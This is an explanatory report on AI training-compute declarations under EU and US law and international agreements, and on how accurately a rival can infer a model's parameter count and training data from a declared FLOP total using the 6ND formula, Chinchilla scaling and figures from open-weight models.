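# What declared training compute reveals about model scale and developer roadmaps

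## What a compute declaration is and who reads it

A compute declaration is a formal statement by an AI developer of how much computation it used, or plans to use, to train a model. The developer makes it to a regulator or to the body that runs an international agreement. The European Union already requires one for large models, and some proposals to limit AI development depend on something similar, because nobody can enforce a ceiling on training without knowing how much was done. Competitors also want the figure, because if they learn how much computation went into a rival's model, and when, they can try to work out how big the model is, how much data it took, how efficiently the rival trains and when its next release is due.

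### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions and that start out close to random. The developer cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model guess each token from the ones before it. After each batch of guesses the training software shifts every parameter slightly, in the direction that would have made the guesses better. Both the guessing and the correcting consist of arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP spent on one model. (Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. A declaration concerns the total.)

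This first stage is pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning. A compute total usually includes reinforcement learning, and if a developer declares one number for both stages, a reader cannot tell how much compute went into each.

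The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training compute exceeds roughly 130 times that amount.

### Why laws use compute as a trigger

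Developers can estimate training compute before a model exists, because they reserve chips before a large run begins and so know roughly how many FLOP it will take. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help somebody build a weapon, by contrast, needs a model to test. The European Commission also considers compute practical because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in a single figure that developers can estimate without much trouble, though the Commission concedes that this figure is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) repeat the usual case for compute, including the claim that outsiders can verify it, but they think that claim holds only if everybody counts the same things.

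The EU's *AI Act* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider takes on extra duties to assess and reduce risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before they start the main pretraining run, so it may receive the notice before training begins. The notice must give the total to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and describe how the provider arrived at it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply.

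California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the State of California's law on frontier models, a developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition and list. In both states the compute total determines which developers have duties, but the report doesn't have to include it. A rival reading a report learns at most that the developer considers its model to be above 10^26, and even that is uncertain, since a cautious developer can publish a report for a smaller model.

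The compute thresholds are in dispute. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. In the United States, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25. He put the leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

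### Declarations under an agreement to limit AI

A threshold law has to establish whether a model is above or below the threshold. An agreement to limit development must also assure each party that the others are not secretly training something larger. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Domestic law is gradually moving in the same direction. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government's AI testing centre set bounds on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious candidate for such bounds.

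*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a treaty body might check declarations. It covers training that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and rules of the form "no model trained with more than X operations". The verifier checks that each declared use of compute is what the developer claims, including that the declared run produced the declared model. The verifier also looks for undeclared uses, first by accounting for all the work done in known data centres and then by searching for hidden data centres.

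One of their methods shows how the two jobs connect. Power meters and other sensors in a data centre estimate how much computation the chips performed over some period. The verifier reruns samples of the declared work on chips that both sides trust, to check the declarations, and then adds the declarations up. If the total falls well short of the sensor estimate, some of the compute went to something undeclared. The verifier needs the declared total to be fairly exact, because a developer could hide a run behind a vague figure.

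Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could probably still get around the hardware-based checks, which need much more research, while whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation. They want the whole process to be confidential, by which they mainly mean protecting models, data and code from theft. Total training compute doesn't fit that definition well, because in many agreements the parties have promised to reveal it, at least to the verifier.

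Some recent proposals would have companies declare compute in another unit, chip-hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log everything its chips do and publish the share of chip-hours that goes to each activity. In the paper's illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without an agreement to reallocate compute and 20% with one. Anthropic has already released a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Such figures reveal more about a company's priorities than about any single model.

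A reader can convert the chip-hours for a particular run to FLOP by multiplying them by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice. In one of the European Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 40% it would be 5.3 × 10^23.

### What counts towards the total

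Developers do a lot of computing that never updates the final model's parameters, and rule makers disagree about how much of it to count. The European Commission starts from the principle that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, reinforcement learning, and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by a model) that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

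The Commission lets providers leave out several large items, including safety tests, the training of auxiliary models that score attempts in reinforcement learning, and research whose only product is what people learn from it. An abandoned training run presumably falls under the research exclusion if the developer does not reuse its parameters or outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, the "parent". The compute used to train the parent does not count, but on a plain reading of the rule about synthetic data, the compute the parent uses to generate private training data for the new model does.

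Casper and colleagues consider exclusions of this sort loopholes. They would count discarded branches of development and the training of teacher models, and they criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers count only end-to-end training. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that, by their account, taught V3 much of its ability. They would still exclude work that only reduces risks to society, as well as free public resources. A developer could abuse the exemption for public resources by openly releasing a half-finished model and then building on it, so they suggest that regulators count anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so.

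The American statutes define training compute much more briefly. California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", and the definition does not mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or teacher models. New York's original act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of the distilled model's own compute, but legislators removed that clause in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The law firm Cooley warns that reinforcement learning can now push a model over the compute threshold when pretraining alone did not.

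An invented example shows how far apart two honest declarants can end up. Suppose a developer spends compute on one model as follows.

| Activity | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Final training only | Commission's rules | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | counts | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | counts | counts | counts |
| Private synthetic data | 1 | – | counts | counts |
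| Abandoned pretraining run | 3 | – | – | counts |
| Training a teacher model | 5 | – | – | counts |
| **Declared total** | | **8** | **9** | **17** |

The largest answer is about twice the smallest, and it is the only one above 10^26. Measurement error adds more uncertainty. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a declared 9.0 × 10^25 could mean anything from 6.3 × 10^25 to 11.7 × 10^25, and the second significant figure implies more precision than the Commission requires. A rival who does not know which rules the developer followed has to allow for both sources of uncertainty.

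Casper and colleagues propose that developers file an itemised report that an auditor can check. The report would clear up most of the ambiguity for a verifier. It would also be more useful to a rival than the total alone, because it would separate pretraining compute from the rest.

### Readers and forms

How much a declaration reveals depends on who sees it. A verifier has to test the claim and may need logs or staff interviews, whereas a regulator applying a threshold may need only the total and the method behind it. The public mostly wants to know that someone competent has checked it. Foreign governments are the difficult case because, under a treaty, the developer's country owes them assurance, but they may also have their own developers who want to catch up. A rival can be one of these governments or another company.

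Companies already treat these audiences differently. When the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it saw internal evidence that the public did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. A filing can also reach more readers after a developer submits it. New York's regulator may, at its discretion, share safety incident reports and summaries of risk assessments with other government bodies, though the law exempts these documents from public disclosure requests.

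A developer can declare an exact figure, a band such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, or a rough ceiling. Anthropic volunteered a rough ceiling in December 2026, when it said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Because the statement covered only most of the models, the largest may have used more. A declaration made before a training run describes a plan that may change, while one made afterwards describes a model the developer may already have released. If a developer files a declaration for every model it trains, readers can estimate how fast its training compute is growing.

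Even an exact compute total does not determine a model's size. The European Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters trained with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and another with 2.6 billion parameters trained with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To tell such models apart, a rival needs other information, some of which may already be public. Which facts can a rival derive from a declaration, and how many of them did it already have?

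## Calculating model size and training data from total compute

A simple formula relates total training compute to two quantities a rival would like to know, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A declaration gives only the total compute, so the rival also needs an estimate of the ratio of tokens to parameters. Research on how best to divide training compute between parameters and tokens offers an estimate, though it is much less reliable than the formula.

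### Six operations per parameter per token

With C for training compute in FLOP, N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the formula is:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of FLOP used per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass works back through the layers from the error in the prediction. It takes 4 FLOP per parameter because it needs two multiply-and-add steps, one to calculate how the parameter should change and one to carry the error back to the previous layer.

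Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and said when it holds. It omits some of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted computation involves no parameters and grows with the context, the length of text the model handles at once. As a fraction of the rest of the forward pass, it equals the context length divided by 12 times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. In a model 16,384 wide, a context of 2,048 tokens adds about 1%, but one of 131,072 tokens would add two-thirds. The estimate is therefore reliable only if very long documents make up a small part of training.

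The 6ND approximation is accurate for ordinary context lengths. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compared it with a full count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. The approximation also matches the European Commission's total for its small model example, since 6 × 3.8 billion parameters × 3.3 trillion tokens is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

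Readers can misinterpret compute figures if they don't know how operations and repeated data are counted. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, but some sources count it as one, which halves the total. Epoch AI's version of the formula also multiplies by the number of passes over the data, so D includes repeats. Hoffmann's team, for example, went through Wikipedia 3.4 times when training their main model. A rival who calculates D therefore learns how much text the model processed, which may be more than the developer owns.

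### The compute-optimal ratio

A declared total of 10^26 FLOP could come from training a model with 100 billion parameters on 167 trillion tokens, or one with 10 trillion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. Developers favor some splits between parameters and tokens because they give a much lower pretraining loss than others. The split with the lowest loss for a given budget is called compute-optimal, and a rival can start by guessing that the developer aimed for it.

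Kaplan and colleagues made the first influential estimate of that split. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Over the next two years, developers trained most of their very large models, including GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion), on roughly 300 billion tokens.

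Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, then trained more than 400 models and came to a different answer. They used three methods:

1. They trained models of many fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and recorded the loss along the way. At each of 1,500 levels of compute they looked up which run had the lowest loss.
2. They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of different sizes on each. A model that is too small does badly, and so does a large one that sees too little data, so the losses for one budget form a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley and read the best size off the bottom.
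3. They fitted a single equation to the final losses, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Here E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text exactly. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. Minimising L with 6ND held constant gives the best N and D for any budget.

The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. At 0.50, N and D grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. The number of tokens per parameter (r) then stays the same at every budget. In the first method's projections, r is close to 20. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP.

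To test the result, the team trained a model called Chinchilla on about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 60.0% for Gopher. Researchers have since called the rule of 20 tokens per parameter "Chinchilla scaling". But the team had only these two comparable large runs. A budget of 10^26 FLOP is about 30,000 times the largest budget in their second method, and they saw hints that the best models at high budgets might be smaller than they had projected.

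Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement with Kaplan mainly to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for short and long runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing the method one step at a time. They started with exponents of 0.86 and 0.84 on two datasets. Counting the arithmetic in the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered both to about 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an opening period of gentle adjustments that took up too much of the small models' training, lowered them to 0.60. Matching the learning rate's decline to the length of each run, the change Hoffmann's team had considered most important, lowered them only to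 0.57. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size then produced 0.52 and 0.50, even without any decline in the learning rate.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. Kaplan's team had not counted embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers. These are a trivial share of a large model's parameters but a big share of a tiny one's, and many of Kaplan's models were tiny. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's own equation under Kaplan's conditions, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, which had seemed to contradict Chinchilla. A rival can therefore disregard Kaplan's exponents.

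### Later corrections to the rule of 20

The third Chinchilla method never agreed well with the other two. As published, its equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team trained Chinchilla on 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper, fitted the equation again and got a ratio of around 20. Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and rounding in the published values made the fit worse.

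The mistake would change a rival's estimates of model size and training data. At 10^26 FLOP, the original equation gives about 420 billion parameters and 39 trillion tokens, while the corrected one gives about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another flaw in the original paper, whose parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways that differ by up to 15.2%. This flaw turned out to be harmless because the ratio of tokens to parameters stays near 20 under all three.

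The second method has problems too, and several developers have relied on it. Meta used it in 2024 to plan its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's experiments pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 41 tokens per parameter. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the method errs because a loss valley is not really a parabola, and that off-centre choices of model size make the error worse. On Meta's data, they calculate, the method overstates the best number of tokens by about 60%. Correcting for this, and enlarging the model to use the same compute, lowers the ratio from 41 to about 16. A rival trying to infer the model's size would still need the ratio of 41, because Meta believed that figure when it planned the run.

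More recent work questions whether one ratio of training tokens to parameters suits every developer. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinchilla's equation wrongly treats the benefits of size and data as independent, and adds an exponent on the sum of the size and data terms. In both equations the best ratio changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where α and β are the exponents on size and data, so it is constant only if α and β are equal. With the new equation, each tenfold rise in compute lowers the best ratio by about a fifth on one public collection of training runs and raises it by about a fifth on Meta's own runs. The choice of equation matters even more when extrapolating to larger amounts of compute. Extrapolated from the public collection to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Chinchilla's equation gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new equation and estimates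 taken directly from the data give 20 to 40.

Even if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows, its value can differ between developers. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) supports the result that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, but derives the ratio from two fitted coefficients, one for data and one for size. The ratio is the cube of their quotient, so a 10% error in the quotient changes the ratio by about a third. Tokens also vary in how much text they cover. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the stable quantity is bytes of text per parameter, so a developer whose tokens each cover more text should use fewer of them per parameter.

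### Solving for parameters and tokens

Once the rival has settled on a value of r, the rest is short. By definition D = rN. Putting that into the formula gives C ≈ 6rN², and therefore:

N = √(C / 6r)

D = √(Cr / 6)

If a developer declares 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, and we assume 20 tokens per parameter, then 6r is 120, and 10^26 divided by 120 is about 8.33 × 10^23. The square root is about 9.13 × 10^11, so the model has about 910 billion parameters. It was trained on 20 times as many tokens, or about 18 trillion. As a check, 6 × 9.13 × 10^11 × 1.83 × 10^13 is about 10^26.

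If the developer used 60 tokens per parameter, the same total implies about 530 billion parameters and 32 trillion tokens, compared with about 200 billion parameters and 82 trillion tokens at 400 tokens per parameter. The table also includes totals a quarter as large and four times as large.

| Training compute (FLOP) | r = 20 | r = 60 | r = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 456 billion parameters, 9.1 trillion tokens | 264 billion, 15.8 trillion | 102 billion, 40.8 trillion |
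| 10^26 | 913 billion, 18.3 trillion | 527 billion, 31.6 trillion | 204 billion, 81.6 trillion |
| 4 × 10^26 | 1.83 trillion, 36.5 trillion | 1.05 trillion, 63.2 trillion | 408 billion, 163 trillion |

Going down any column, compute rises fourfold at each step but the number of parameters only doubles, because a larger model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters also trains on more tokens. This square-root relationship helps a rival because it shrinks errors. If the declared total is wrong by a factor of four, the estimates of N and D are each wrong by a factor of two. The 30% inaccuracy that the European Commission tolerates changes the estimate of N by only about 15%.

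A fourfold error in r also makes the estimate of N wrong by a factor of two, but in the opposite direction, because a higher ratio means a smaller model. Errors in C and r can therefore cancel or compound. If a rival overestimates both by a factor of four, its estimate of N is right and its estimate of D is four times too high. If it overestimates C and underestimates r by that same factor, N is four times too high and D is right.

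In practice, r is the larger source of uncertainty. Raising r from 20 to 400 changes the estimate of N by a factor of about 4.5 even when the rival knows C exactly, so a more precise declaration wouldn't help. The competing extrapolations in Videau and colleagues differ at least ninefold in r, and so about threefold in N.

### What the rival has to assume

The calculation depends on three assumptions, and the first is the value of r, the ratio of training tokens to parameters. A rival could run experiments to find the best ratio for its own data and training settings, but the best ratio for the declaring developer may differ. The developer also may not have aimed for the best ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often prefer overtraining,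 which means training a smaller model on more tokens so that it is cheaper to run. Czech and colleagues write that developers still frequently train the largest models in a family near the compute-optimal point and deliberately overtrain the small and medium ones. A ratio near 20 is therefore a more reasonable first guess for a flagship than for the smaller models in its family, if the rival can tell which model the declaration covers.

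The rival must also assume that the model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and Epoch AI counts only these active parameters when it applies the formula. For such a model, the calculation gives the number of active parameters but not the total.

Finally, the rival must assume that the whole total went into pretraining. The invented developer from the previous section used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining but would declare 9 × 10^25 under the European Commission's rules. At 20 tokens per parameter, the declared figure gives 866 billion parameters and the pretraining figure 707 billion, so the rival overestimates the model's size by 22%. Under rules that counted the whole project, at 17 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate would be 1.19 trillion parameters, which is 68% too high. The formula's factor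 of 6 is also wrong for some of the other compute in the total. A model that is only generating text, such as synthetic data, makes no backward pass and so uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If the report were itemised, the rival could avoid these errors by putting only the pretraining figure, 6 × 10^25, into the formula.

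## How accurate the calculation is on models with published figures

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, publish the number of parameters and often the number of training tokens. A rival can therefore test the calculation on these models by starting from training compute alone and checking the results against the published figures. With an assumed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the calculation comes close for one flagship from 2024, but it overstates the number of active parameters in nine models from 2025 and 2026 by a factor of 3.5 to 15. A better estimate of the ratio removes most of that error for flagships, but not for small models.

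### Predictions at 20 tokens per parameter

Meta's report gives the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches 6ND according to *Compute-intensive models*, a public spreadsheet of large training runs. Epoch AI lists a total for EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, and the parameters and tokens of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The remaining figures for 2026 come from the developers' reports: *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For Llama 3 8B, the software company Druva gives roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which works out to about 15 trillion tokens.

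For models without a published compute total, the table uses 6ND, with active parameters as N and pretraining tokens as D. Those rows test only the guess at r and can't show whether 6ND is right. In them, the estimate of N is off by a factor of √(actual r / 20).

| Model | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Predicted parameters | Active parameters | Total parameters | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens | Actual r |
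|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 38 | 563 billion | 405 billion | 405 billion | 11.3 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 0.72 | 77 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1.5 trillion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (2025) | 2.7 | 150 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 14 trillion | 438 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 | 157 billion | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
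| A.X K2 (2026) | 1.6 | 116 billion | 33 billion | 688 billion | 2.3 trillion | 8.2 trillion | 248 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 6.6 | 235 billion | 55 billion | 550 billion | 4.7 trillion | 20 trillion | 364 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 | 284 billion | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 33 trillion | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 2.5 | 144 billion | 13 billion | 284 billion | 2.9 trillion | 32 trillion | 2,462 |
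| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 2.1 | 133 billion | 23.6 billion | 379 billion | 2.7 trillion | 15.1 trillion | 640 |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | 4.2 | 188 billion | 32 billion | 35 billion | 3.8 trillion | 21.9 trillion | 680 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B (2026) | 0.61 | 72 billion | 4.7 billion | 37 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21.9 trillion | 4,699 |

The predicted parameter count for Llama 3.1 405B is only 39% too high, because Meta was aiming for what it believed to be the compute-optimal ratio, 41 training tokens per parameter. For Llama 3 8B, which Meta released the same year, the prediction is nearly ten times the actual count.

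Training EXAONE 4.0, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took between 2.5 and 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP each, so the calculation gives about 150 billion parameters for each model. Flash actually uses 13 billion parameters per token, and the other two use 32 billion. Their total sizes range from 32 billion for EXAONE to 1 trillion for Kimi K2.

### Overtraining

Most of the error comes from overtraining, which reduces the compute needed to run a model. A compute-optimal model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have about 144 billion parameters. Flash has 13 billion active parameters, so it needs about one-eleventh as much arithmetic to generate each token, but its pretraining loss is somewhat higher than the compute-optimal model's would be.

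Reasoning models strengthen the incentive to make models smaller because they write out long chains of thought before answering. Druva estimates that they use ten to twenty times as many tokens for the same job. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* lists such reasoning, along with overtraining and distillation, among the reasons that leading models shrank.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that tokens per active parameter in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. That is roughly 400 tokens per parameter. The four 2026 flagships in the table have ratios between 248 and 673, with a geometric mean of about 440, so growth seems to have slowed a lot for flagships.

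Smaller models are much more overtrained, partly because developers reuse their data. The K2-Horizon team trained four models on the same 21.9 trillion tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters ranged from 680 for the 32-billion-parameter model to about 5,800 for the one with 3.8 billion. DeepSeek likewise used 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash, although Pro has almost four times as many active parameters. The square-root formula assumes that N and D rise together within a family, but D hardly changed in these two.

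### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model has a small routing network that chooses which groups of parameters, called experts, process each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts in each layer and uses 6 per token, plus one that processes every token. Idle experts add nothing to training compute, so their parameters can't be inferred from it. The predicted parameter count for Kimi K2, 157 billion, is about five times the active count and less than a sixth of the total.

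Mixture of experts and overtraining are separate causes of error. The calculation overstates the size of EXAONE 4.0 by a factor of 4.7 and that of K2-Horizon 32B by a factor of 5.8, even though both models are dense.

Published tables of tokens-per-parameter ratios can also mislead. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open models, divides training tokens by total parameters, which gives 91 for DBRX, a 2024 model, while dividing by active parameters gives 333. The tracker's method gives Kimi K2 a ratio of 15.5, which makes it look almost compute-optimal. Using its trillion total parameters in 6ND would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, over thirty times the compute its training took.

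Sparse designs also make the 6ND formula less accurate. The formula omits attention arithmetic, which does not shrink when a model uses fewer experts and so becomes a larger share of the total. For K2-Horizon 36B-A4B, attention adds about a third to 6ND when counted by Kaplan and colleagues' method, even at an ordinary training context of 8,192 tokens. The final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a choice of word, adds another 14%. An accurate declaration for that model would be almost 50% above the figure in the table, and would raise a rival's estimate of N by a further 22%. For the K2-Horizon flagship, the two omissions add about 20% to compute and 9% to the estimate of N. Such omissions can also matter legally. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and an extra 3% or so would take it over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

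### Compute spent outside the main run

Reinforcement learning inflates the estimates of N and D more when it takes up a larger share of the declared compute. If it accounts for a quarter of the total, the estimate of N is 15% too high, and if it accounts for half, the estimate is 41% too high.

The K2-Horizon report provides some of the best current evidence on that share, but in days rather than FLOP. Post-training of the flagship took 13.3 days, with 4.7 spent on reinforcement learning and 8.6 on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. These durations are hard to convert to FLOP because the team trained a separate copy of the model for each of five subjects, some at the same time, and then merged the copies.

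Fine-tuning gives a rough range for the compute used in reinforcement learning. It used 330 billion tokens, or about 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 2% of pretraining. If reinforcement learning used compute at the same daily rate, it came to about 1% of pretraining. If all five copies ran for the full 4.7 days, each at that rate, it came to about 6%, which would raise the estimate of N by only 3%. For comparison, the A.X K2 team kept about 0.3 trillion of its 8.5 trillion tokens for all of post-training. Token counts understate the compute used in reinforcement learning, though, because the model has to write each attempt (2 FLOP per parameter per token) before training on it (another 6), and attempts the developer throws away still use 2.

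Neither model is very useful for estimating how a company that relies heavily on reinforcement learning divides its training compute. The share used for reinforcement learning in a closed frontier model is one of the things rivals would most like to know, but they can't work it out from a single total.

Distillation can also raise the estimates, depending on the counting rules. For DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the developers first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. The final model then generated its own answers and was trained to match the probabilities the specialists gave each token. Nvidia used more than ten specialists. If a declaration includes the compute used to train the specialists, the estimates of N and D will both be too high. Leaving it out makes the estimates more accurate, but a rival will then underestimate how much compute the developer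 needed to produce the model.

Continued pretraining of an old checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly or fully trained model) has the opposite effect if the developer declares only the new run. Epoch AI includes the earlier training when it calculates totals, but a declarant might not. For example, the team behind the K2-Horizon flagship trained it in two phases, of 7.05 and 8.05 trillion tokens, with different data. Declaring only the second phase would lower the estimates of N and D by 27% each.

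Failed stretches of training are a smaller problem. The K2-Horizon team rolled its flagship back 40 times after training became unstable, and retrained from an earlier checkpoint each time. If every rollback had been as deep as the deepest in its phase, the rollbacks would have added 36% to the compute and 17% to the estimate of N, but the true figures are presumably far lower.

### Repeated data, synthetic data and number formats

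Because D includes repeats, it can exceed the amount of text a developer has. Epoch AI estimates that two models from 2023, LLaMA-65B and CodeT5+, went through their data an average of 1.09 and 10.8 times, respectively. A rival who assumed a single pass would have overestimated LLaMA-65B's dataset by 9% and put CodeT5+'s at almost 11 times its actual size.

Synthetic data makes D harder to interpret. About 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon family's pretraining tokens are synthetic, so the token count is a poor measure of how much human writing the team collected. Generating the synthetic tokens also took compute. If a model with 30 billion active parameters generated all 10 trillion, it would have used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 28% of the flagship's pretraining compute. The European Commission's rules would probably exempt this compute, since the team released its data.

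Number formats can also cause confusion. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, but an operation counts as one FLOP in any format, and Epoch AI makes no adjustment. If the developer counted operations directly, the format introduces no error. If the developer or a rival calculated compute from chip-hours, they need the peak speed for the format used in training. An H100 has about twice the peak speed in FP8 as in BF16, so a rival who assumes BF16 for an FP8 run halves the compute estimate and underestimates both N and D by 29%. Assuming FP8 for a BF16 run overestimates both by 41%.

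Developers are moving to even shorter number formats. Nvidia did most of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining arithmetic in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, keeping some parts of the network at higher precision. To measure the effect of the lower precision, it branched off copies at three points in the run and trained them in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. The difference in training loss averaged less than 0.4%. When a run mixes formats, no single peak speed applies, so chip-hours become a worse guide to FLOP.

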